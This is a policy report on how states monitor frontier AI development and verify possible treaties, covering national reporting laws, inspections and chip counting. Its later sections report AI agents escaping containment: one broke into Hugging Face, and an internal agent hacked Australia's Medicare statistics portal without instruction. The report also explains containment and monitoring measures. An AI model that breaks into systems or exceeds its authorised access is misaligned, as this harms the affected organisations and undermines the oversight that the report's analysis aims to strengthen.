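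AI Frontiers gives little detail on what would follow if inspectors found a banned project. It says more about the case where one government refuses or withdraws access. The other government could then restrict exports, sabotage key chip suppliers, or corrupt its rival's training data. These options are hard to reconcile with the rest of the commentary, which warns that retaliatory sabotage between the two countries could grow into a wider conflict.

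Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not specify a penalty. Their inspectorate would report an anomaly and visit the site, but another body would have to decide what to do next.

### What each state needs on the first day

All three designs rely on national institutions from the moment they take effect. MIRI's proposal states most of the requirements for these institutions. In the other two proposals, the requirements follow from what the inspectors would do.

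| | MIRI's draft | Whole-lab inspection | Uppsala inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | A ban on large training runs, a duty to report clusters, penalties for restricted research, and protection for whistleblowers | A duty on AI companies to admit foreign inspectors and open their records | A duty on grid operators, chip exporters and cloud companies to supply data, and a right of entry for inspectors |
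| Officials | An agency that knows the country's AI researchers and can punish violations | An authority that can halt a project, and skilled inspectors to send abroad | An office that can explain an anomaly and take inspectors to the site |
| Information | The location of every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents | A list of frontier projects, and the chip producers' sales records | Figures for normal power use and chip imports, so that unusual ones stand out |
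| Equipment | Secure sites for relocated chips, with tamper-proof cameras and limits on network speed | Read-only accounts on company systems | Data links to the international network |

A state could not begin from nothing under the timetable in MIRI's draft. On day 1, officials start monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents and send people to the big data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. They reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and clusters above 100 by day 100. The order makes sense because large clusters hold most of the chips and could break the rules fastest. On MIRI's figures, which assume a faster type of calculation than the earlier example did, 10,000 chips could perform a banned run in 28 hours. A cluster of 5,000 could do it in about two and a third days, well before the day 10 deadline for monitoring it. MIRI says governments should already be tracking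 clusters of that size before the treaty takes effect.

The draft is less consistent about small clusters. Its main text gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the appendix timetable gives them until the second year to register the smallest ones. The longer period is probably the realistic one.

Scholefield and colleagues also recommend their own treaty, which depends even more explicitly on national bodies. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Several governments had already set up such institutes when they wrote the paper in early 2025. The power to pause development would be new for a body like CAISI, so national legislatures would probably have to act before the network could work as proposed.

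### How much of MIRI's plan begins at home

An appendix to MIRI's draft describes six stages, and the treaty takes effect only in the fourth. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI development. Both governments start tracking chips and research, share some of what they find, and fund work on verification methods. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. In the third, they negotiate the treaty's limits and test ways to check how chips are used. The last two stages are for working out how to make superintelligence safe and then building it.

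National monitoring starts three stages before the treaty does, in the same stage as the joint declaration. From the outset, each government collects information partly to show it to the other. Governments would also know roughly which treaty they were preparing for, so they could count chips in the units it uses and avoid the mismatched counts of a purely bottom-up design.

MIRI's authors call the stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, so the stages are weak evidence of what they want. Their separate list of measures that governments could take now is stronger evidence. It includes locating AI chips, setting up a federal team to assess models, and arranging for American AI companies to confidentially tell key officials about important developments. None of these requires China's consent. The authors also admit that the political will for the full treaty does not exist, so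 national measures are the part of their programme that a government could start on.

Whole-lab inspection could also begin at home. AI Frontiers suggests that after a domestic political shock, the United States could put inspectors into its own companies, slow development there, and then offer China a reciprocal arrangement. This sequence is close to bottom-up design, except that foreign inspectors would get direct access instead of relying on reports from the host government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no sequence for building their inspectorate.

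### The October letter and the Shanghai organisation

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to deal with AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containment, which means preventing a model from reaching outside systems during testing, and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The scientists also want developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and to adopt strict containment standards immediately rather than wait for governments.

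The letter followed a series of escapes from test environments. In the best known, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, told BetaKit that the signatories were concerned about such failures and hoped to improve the situation (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, but he has also described the incidents as mainly engineering failures.

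The open letter has no legal force, and even if governments created the body, it would have less authority than BetaKit suggests by calling it a "regulator". The signatories want developers to report every security incident that involves a containment failure, which would be a form of monitoring if states made it law. But press accounts of the letter don't mention any right for the body to enter laboratories, demand records or punish developers that don't report. Without such powers, it would learn mostly what companies chose to tell it, unless national authorities forced them to report.

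Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated a stronger body, a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models as well as collect incident reports, according to BetaKit. The board is still only an idea. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

China has gone further in creating an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) says China first proposed the organisation a year earlier. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental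 organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

The Chinese government has presented WAICO mainly as a development project. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) cites the Foreign Ministry's earlier statement that the proposal reflected the hopes of the Global South and aimed to narrow the gap in access to AI. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, President Xi described the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres argued there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

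None of the published summaries of the agreement mentions inspections, compulsory reporting or limits on training. The full text could contain such a clause, though Chinese state media would have had little reason to leave it out. On the reported terms, WAICO has no power to monitor AI developers. Its members would have to negotiate that power separately.

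## What a national monitoring system needs, and what states had by late 2026

A national monitoring system supplies the laws, officials and records that a treaty would need on its first day. It has seven parts: a legal duty to report, a threshold that triggers the duty, access to models and company records, staff and computers to test the models, secure handling of secrets, incident reporting, and an official able to act. Each depends to some extent on the one before it. By late 2026 the European Union had the most complete set on paper, while the United States and Britain had experienced testers with few legal powers.

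### The seven parts in working order

Without a legal duty to report, officials learn only what a company decides to tell them. The United States briefly had such a duty under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the federal government has relied on agreements with companies since then. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and CAISI later renegotiated their terms to suit the new administration.

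By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under these agreements, including some of unreleased models. But a developer without an agreement has no obligations to CAISI.

A threshold determines when the duty applies to a company. Biden's order based it on training compute, while Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 bases it on a model's hacking ability. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design a classified test and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the White House, CISA and the Pentagon.

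This threshold imposes no duty on developers. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, but if it doesn't, the NSA may never see the model. Because the test is classified, it is also hard for a company to work out alone whether its model is covered. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it.

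Officials with a right of access but no threshold would have to choose which models to examine from the thousands that companies and universities train. They might well choose the best-known models, even if others were more dangerous. The type of access also matters, because a model sold to the public refuses many harmful requests. A tester who sees only that version learns how well the refusals work and much less about what the model can do. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

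Access to records is rarer. In October 2026 Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary committee that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of Australian government websites by its models, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The committee had no transcripts of its own, so it could not check how thorough the search was.

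Testers without access can examine only the public version of a model, usually after release. Access is also wasted if there are too few testers to use it, and the United States has a severe shortage of them. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a British budget of about $80 million. At the salaries given earlier for senior engineers in frontier AI, $500,000 to $3 million, CAISI's whole budget would hire three to 20 of them, with nothing left for computers. The EU's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. China publishes no comparable figure for the officials who review AI models.

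A short-staffed agency has to buy in expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale AI developed with the American centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models often answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The test sounds useful, but a government that depends on contractors needs to check who owns them. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

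Secrets are harder to protect when the agency lacks staff, because outsiders then see the tests and perhaps the models. A leaked copy of a model without safeguards is more useful to an attacker than the version on sale, and leaked test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which spoils the test. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. A clause in the June order, quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), offers companies protection for their intellectual property and against disclosure and disloyal insiders.

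Too much secrecy is also a problem. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reports that Congress began asking why in August 2026. Outsiders can no longer judge whether its tests are any good, and neither can the foreign governments that a bottom-up design eventually has to convince.

Incident reporting depends on this security because a useful report often describes a working attack. A company that doubts whether the recipient can keep it secret has a reason to delay the report or leave out details. American agencies now have a good definition of what to report. On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for developers, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes. They define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's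 policies, controls or security. The definition sets no minimum level of harm. The agencies recommend that developers limit each agent's network access, plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its permitted area, preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. All of these practices, including reporting, are voluntary.

The last part is an official who can give companies orders. If nobody reports incidents to that official, the orders will come late or rest on press reports. The United States has the opposite problem, the expertise-authority gap. CAISI may hear of an incident but cannot give orders.

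The administration may be trying to close this gap by moving staff. It planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House will soften its findings to suit the industry. The centre is in a poor position to resist. Its director was fired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent head since. By October it had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"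 in official language.

### One training run in the United States

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue above $500 million plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rate used in the earlier example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would finish it in about 87 days. The company then tests the model for three months and releases it around day 180 in the United States, the EU and Britain.

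On day 1, no federal body has a right to know that the run has started. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, it might hand over an early version soon after day 87 or mention the run beforehand. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the June order invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. In this case that means around day 150, when the model has existed for two months and the company's own staff may have used it every day.

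The federal testers would mainly look for hacking ability, since that is what the classified benchmark measures. The framework came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Biological and chemical risks would remain with CAISI, and the new assessments may build on its existing evaluations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If the NSA found something alarming, it could warn the company and help strengthen the company's defences, but the order gives the NSA no power to delay the release.

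Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much the voluntary label matters. Ropes & Gray (2026) point to the institutions the order creates, especially the NSA's benchmarks and the review window, and Skadden's lawyers think the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. That is plausible, since a later president could make the existing review compulsory. But Trump withdrew an earlier version over worries about competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. In September he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check that they do it.

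The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A large developer of such models must publish its safety framework and, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a report on that model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. In the hypothetical run, such a summary might be California's first official sign of the new model, perhaps before release. The office cannot enter the company's premises or stop the model. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that can afford 100,000 chips.

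New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both laws could lose force because a bipartisan group in Congress released draft legislation in June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws while creating a federal system, according to Pillsbury. If Congress removed the state duties before federal ones were working, the United States would have less monitoring than before.

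### The same run in Brussels, London and Beijing

The EU is entitled to learn of the run much sooner than Washington is. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of knowing that it will. Companies plan runs of this size in advance, and this one is 30 times over the threshold, so the notice could be due before day 1.

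The letter goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

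All of this depends on the European market. A company that has no plans to offer its model in the EU does not have to notify the AI Office, and a company can delay the notice by delaying its decision to sell there. The Commission cannot halt a training run in California, but it can bar the finished model from sale in Europe. That matters a great deal to a company that wants European customers, but not to a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research. The powers are also new. The legal right to inspect source code is useful only if the AI Office has staff skilled enough to assess it, and the office has had much less practice at testing unreleased models than the British have.

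Britain has no law requiring a developer to report a training run. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before release because companies let it. In this example, the institute would hear about the model when the company offered access, probably some time between day 87 and day 180. It could then test the model, suggest changes, warn ministers and publish its findings, but it could not make the company wait. Ministers can review takeovers of AI companies under the National Security and Investment Act, but that power does not cover training a model.

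The British institute is therefore a good test of how much expertise can achieve without legal authority. It has much more money than CAISI, and companies have a reason to cooperate because its expert testers find faults they would rather fix before release. That incentive weakens when a test might delay a valuable product. A company could then shorten the institute's access or refuse it, and the government would have no legal means to stop it.

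If a domestic company in China carried out the same run, its size would trigger no legal duty, because Chinese law sets no compute threshold. Duties come instead from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, which apply to services for the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, it needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and the provincial office usually reviews the application first.

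The tests are strict, but they mainly cover forbidden content. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and commercial violations. When reviewers sample the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. A model that is very good at breaking into networks could still pass, because the standard does not measure that ability. Officials can also demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, but must keep business secrets confidential.

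The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory could finish a training run and use the model internally for a year without filing anything under these rules. The government would very likely hear about it anyway, through officials who approve large data centres or through state investors. But these channels create no register that a foreign government could examine later.

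| | Who is told first | When | Legal force | What that body may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | CAISI or the NSA | Around day 150 under the June order, or earlier if the company agrees | Voluntary | Test and advise |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | In a regular summary of risks from internal use | Binding | Receive reports, while the attorney general can sue |
| European Union | AI Office | Possibly before day 1 | Binding for models meant for the EU market | Demand documents, test, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company |
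| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | When the company offers access | Voluntary | Test, advise and publish |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Binding for services offered to the public | Require tests and refuse approval |

Of these, only the EU requires companies to report a training run, based on its size, before it begins. The United States and China have no such national rule, so neither government could use its current reporting rules to produce a complete list of its own companies' large runs. This is a serious gap for a ban on large runs like the one in the earlier example.

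### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia tested several of these parts at once. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

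OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. It found it later, in a review of billions of past agent runs. The company began that review after its agents' attack on Hugging Face came to light, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its security team had written up the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email said the agent had made the server run commands without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

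Services Australia's security team saw the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, on 15 September, the team confirmed that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's part in this, as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

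The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. The delay had three stages, each with a different cause.

| Stage | Days | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery | Up to 54 | Live monitoring of agents during training and testing |
| From the discovery to the email | At least 29 | A legal duty to report by a deadline |
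| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A known office with staff on duty to receive reports |

When OpenAI knew about the breach and the government did not, Australia had no law requiring the company to report it by a deadline. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, the email would have arrived by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The dates support him, because Services Australia confirmed the weakness two working days after first reading the email. An early, incomplete warning would probably have been enough to start repairs.

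The longest stage is harder to fix by law. A deadline that starts when the company discovers a breach does not help with undiscovered breaches, and it gives a careless company a reason not to search its logs. Live monitoring works better. Kwon said that OpenAI now watches training models in real time and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they should not. KBC reports that this let the company warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare email. That is only one case, and the company itself reported it. A regulator could require such monitoring and inspect the logs, but it would need access to company records and staff who understand them.

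The last nine days of delay were the government's fault. Australia had an AI Safety Institute, but the company wrote to a general inbox at the agency it had hacked, and nobody there passed the message on quickly. Kwon explained that his colleagues had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. A law that required reporting but didn't name a recipient might only have made the company send the same email sooner.

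It is not clear that existing laws elsewhere would have done better. OpenAI is based in California, but most of that state's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The remaining category covers only models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at a statistics portal probably falls outside all of these. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is unclear whether that would cover an unreleased model and a victim in Australia. China's rules give most network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident. That would not have helped here, because the duty falls on the operator of the hacked system, and Services Australia did not know that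 anyone had broken in.

The American definition of October 2026 fits the case best because nobody had told the agent to break into anything, but it is the only definition without legal force.

Australia has begun to add the missing parts. On 10 November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though the government did not publish the review's findings (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). He said that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator would test models independently and impose significant penalties. But the recommendation asks the government only to "consider" compulsory reporting by a deadline, and it sets neither a rule nor a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

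The Australian government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome a reporting duty, which should make the bill easier to pass. Enforcing it will be harder, because the training runs, the logs and most of the staff who could explain them are in the United States. An Australian regulator could fine a company that does business in Australia, but it would need access to records held abroad to find an incident the company had missed or hidden.

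## Which national checks still work between rival states

A domestic regulator can catch a dishonest company by comparing its account with those of its chip supplier, cloud provider and electricity supplier, which have little reason to lie for it. An Australian regulator seeking records from California could try the same, and American investigators might even help. The comparison fails if one government controls all the accounts, so a state checking a rival can't count on it, or on help from the rival's investigators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) plans for cases in which a government gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to work together against the inspectors.

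### A different opponent

Scher and Thiergart assume a rich, determined state that physically holds the chips and has some of the world's most capable intelligence services. They aim to slow a banned training run a hundredfold, so that nine months of training would take at least 75 years. Few domestic rules need to be that hard to break, because a regulator that discovers a violation late can still punish the company.

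*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) divides potential cheaters into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid the cost of a rule would mostly look for flaws in software. Well-funded private groups could also attack some chips physically. States have specialist laboratories but could hardly alter thousands of chips one by one, so the greater danger is that they would tamper with a whole production run at the factory.

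Ansari concludes that monitoring hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers, and that for states it should leave traces inspectors can find. This standard is easier to meet than making the hardware tamper-proof, which Ansari considers unnecessary, but inspectors still have to visit and look for the traces.

States also have to work out who is responsible for a violation. If B finds a banned run at one of A's companies, A's government may have ordered it or may have known nothing about it. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to tell which. A government with good access to its own companies should discover a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its silence would suggest that it was involved. This only works if A has a competent national monitoring system, since otherwise A can plausibly claim ignorance.

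### Sorting the checks

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based mechanisms separately for domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, multilateral treaties and industry self-regulation. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and they leave out whistleblowers and most intelligence work. Together with the other studies, they support a rough sorting of the checks that national regulators and intelligence services use.

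| Check | Value between rivals | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Useful only as claims to test | Evidence from another source |
| Cloud customer records | Low | A provider that the suspected state does not control |
| Chip counts | High at declared sites | Inspectors who choose which chips to examine |
| Model tests | Partial | Proof that the model is the one in use |
| On-site inspection | High | The host's consent and protection for its secrets |
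| Whistleblowers | Uncertain | Safe contact with foreign inspectors |
| National technical means | High for large sites, low for what the chips are doing | The observing state's own satellites and spies |

Even national regulators mostly take company reports on trust. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to confirm them. Under a treaty, such a figure would become a state's declaration, and inspectors would have to test it.

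Cloud providers keep billing records of who rents their chips and for how long. Ansari rates these records a strong fit for domestic regulation but of little use for treaties, because they don't cover chips that a company or ministry owns itself, and the provider may answer to the suspected government. Software classifiers also depend on the cloud operator's cooperation. With it, they can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against a user who is trying to disguise the work.

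Chip counts work better between rival states than some other national checks do, because inspectors can see the evidence for themselves. They don't need to examine every chip. If 5% of the chips on a data centre's register are missing, an inspector who checks 59 entries at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, even if the register lists many thousands. For this to work, the host must not know in advance which entries the inspector will pick, and cameras or seals must prevent the host from moving chips between sites.

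Counting declared chips does not reveal hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that, as violations need less computing, finding hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable. It reports that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The banned run in the earlier example needs about 100,000 chips. Epoch used public sources, so governments with access to sales records could probably trace more of them.

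Chips could also be used to help verify their own location. Servers at known locations would send a chip a coded challenge and time its response. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A regulator could use this check to catch smugglers. A state is harder to catch because it might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure enough against states, and that more secure ones would take at least two more years to develop.

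The methods a country uses to test AI models at home also work between rival states. A set of questions about pathogens can be as useful for testing an American model as a Chinese one, but a foreign tester has more reason than a domestic one to suspect that the developer has swapped the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other.

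Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic, according to Baker and colleagues. But a state might have a strong reason to attack the protection, while Anthropic had little. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

On-site inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as both ready to use and a strong fit for treaties. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. The main obstacle is secrecy, because a foreign inspector may have come to collect a company's secrets, whereas a company can at least go to court if its own regulator leaks them.

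*Verification for International AI Governance* therefore proposes a jointly trusted computing site, like the one compute accounting needs. Baker and colleagues describe such a site, where the inspecting state would supply and guard the computers so it could trust the results. The host would control everything that left the building, and might let out only a "pass" or "fail".

Whistleblowers can also expose attempts to fool the other checks. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so an ordinary frontier project has many potential witnesses. But a secret state project could rely on a small, vetted group under surveillance, and that group could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

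An employee who reports a company to a domestic regulator may have legal protection, but one who reports a state project to a rival state could be charged with treason. Baker and colleagues suggest that states agree to regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder to silence people. They still say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be.

National technical means are tools, such as satellites, that a state uses to observe another state without its cooperation. Intelligence services provide them, and they depend little on domestic regulation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Each of the twenty linked sites in the earlier example would have half that many chips.

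Finding a site also does not reveal what it is computing. Heavy, steady power use might mean AI training, but it could equally come from a climate simulation. A training run has no distinctive signal like the seismic waves that reveal a nuclear test from far away. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that methods that need no cooperation will be of limited use for checking rules about computing.

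### How much the two toolkits share

Ansari recommends three layers of governance, with domestic regulation as the foundation, then bilateral enforcement, then a multilateral treaty. The domestic layer consists of cloud records, workload classifiers, identity checks on cloud customers, the power to cut customers off, and licences for large training runs. None of these five tools appears in the other two layers. The treaty layer relies on inspections, supply-chain controls, and hardware that can measure, prove or stop a chip's work. A government could therefore complete the first layer and still lack most of the tools for the third, so Ansari's ordering gives less support to building nationally first than it seems to.

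Much of that hardware does not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough. Ansari concludes from this that the tools treaties need most are the least mature. That is true of the hardware, but governments could already use inspections and coarse power monitoring, which also suit treaties.

*Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. If those assumptions are too pessimistic, some agreements may become verifiable sooner. The estimate also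 assumes that governments make the effort, but a domestic regulator that can already get what it needs from cloud records has little reason to pay for it.

### Combining checks that can fail

Since every check has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence, which they call layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
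- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

With each layer, inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large stock of undeclared chips exists. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements because a determined state could get around them. Their own layers are also mostly unproven. The three that use staff or spies could start soon, but states could probably get around the technical ones until there is much more research.

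A cheating state needs to get past only one of the four tasks, and it will pick the one where it is least likely to be caught. Good sensors in declared data centres do little to deter a government that has a secret one. National experience helps least with finding secret projects, because domestic regulators rarely have to search for something their own government is hiding. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research and puts the search for covert projects in a separate group.

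### An illustration: when does cheating pay?

Suppose state A is deciding whether to break the ban on large training runs, and state B is trying to catch it. The numbers below are invented. A gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if B detects it. Complying brings neither a gain nor a loss. If p is the probability of detection, the average value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL.

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when this value is zero or less, which means when

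p ≥ G/(G + L).

If G is 3 and L is 1, p must be at least 0.75. A single check that catches a violation half the time is not enough. Two such checks, if independent, both miss the violation with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so together they raise p to exactly 0.75. But if A controls one of them, p falls back to 0.5.

| Checks, each with a 0.5 chance of detection | p | Average value of cheating to A |
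|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two, both independent of A | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two, one controlled by A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three, one controlled by A | 0.75 | 0 |

A's national system might have a chip register, power data and company reports. For B, these are a single source, because all three come from A's government. If that government is cheating, all three could be false, and they would add nothing to p. They could still catch a company that was cheating without the government's help.

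The two checks also have to cover the same way of cheating. If one monitors declared chips and the other searches for hidden ones, A can cheat with either kind and face only a 0.5 chance of detection.

The formula also helps explain why domestic regulators can rely on lighter checks. If a regulator can impose a loss nine times as large as the gain, a detection probability of 0.1 is enough. In the example, a single check would also be enough if B raised A's loss from 1 to 3, but severe retaliation may hurt B as well.

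Detection also has to come early enough to matter. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret programme could catch up. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. Shorter warning means more monitoring is needed to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8.

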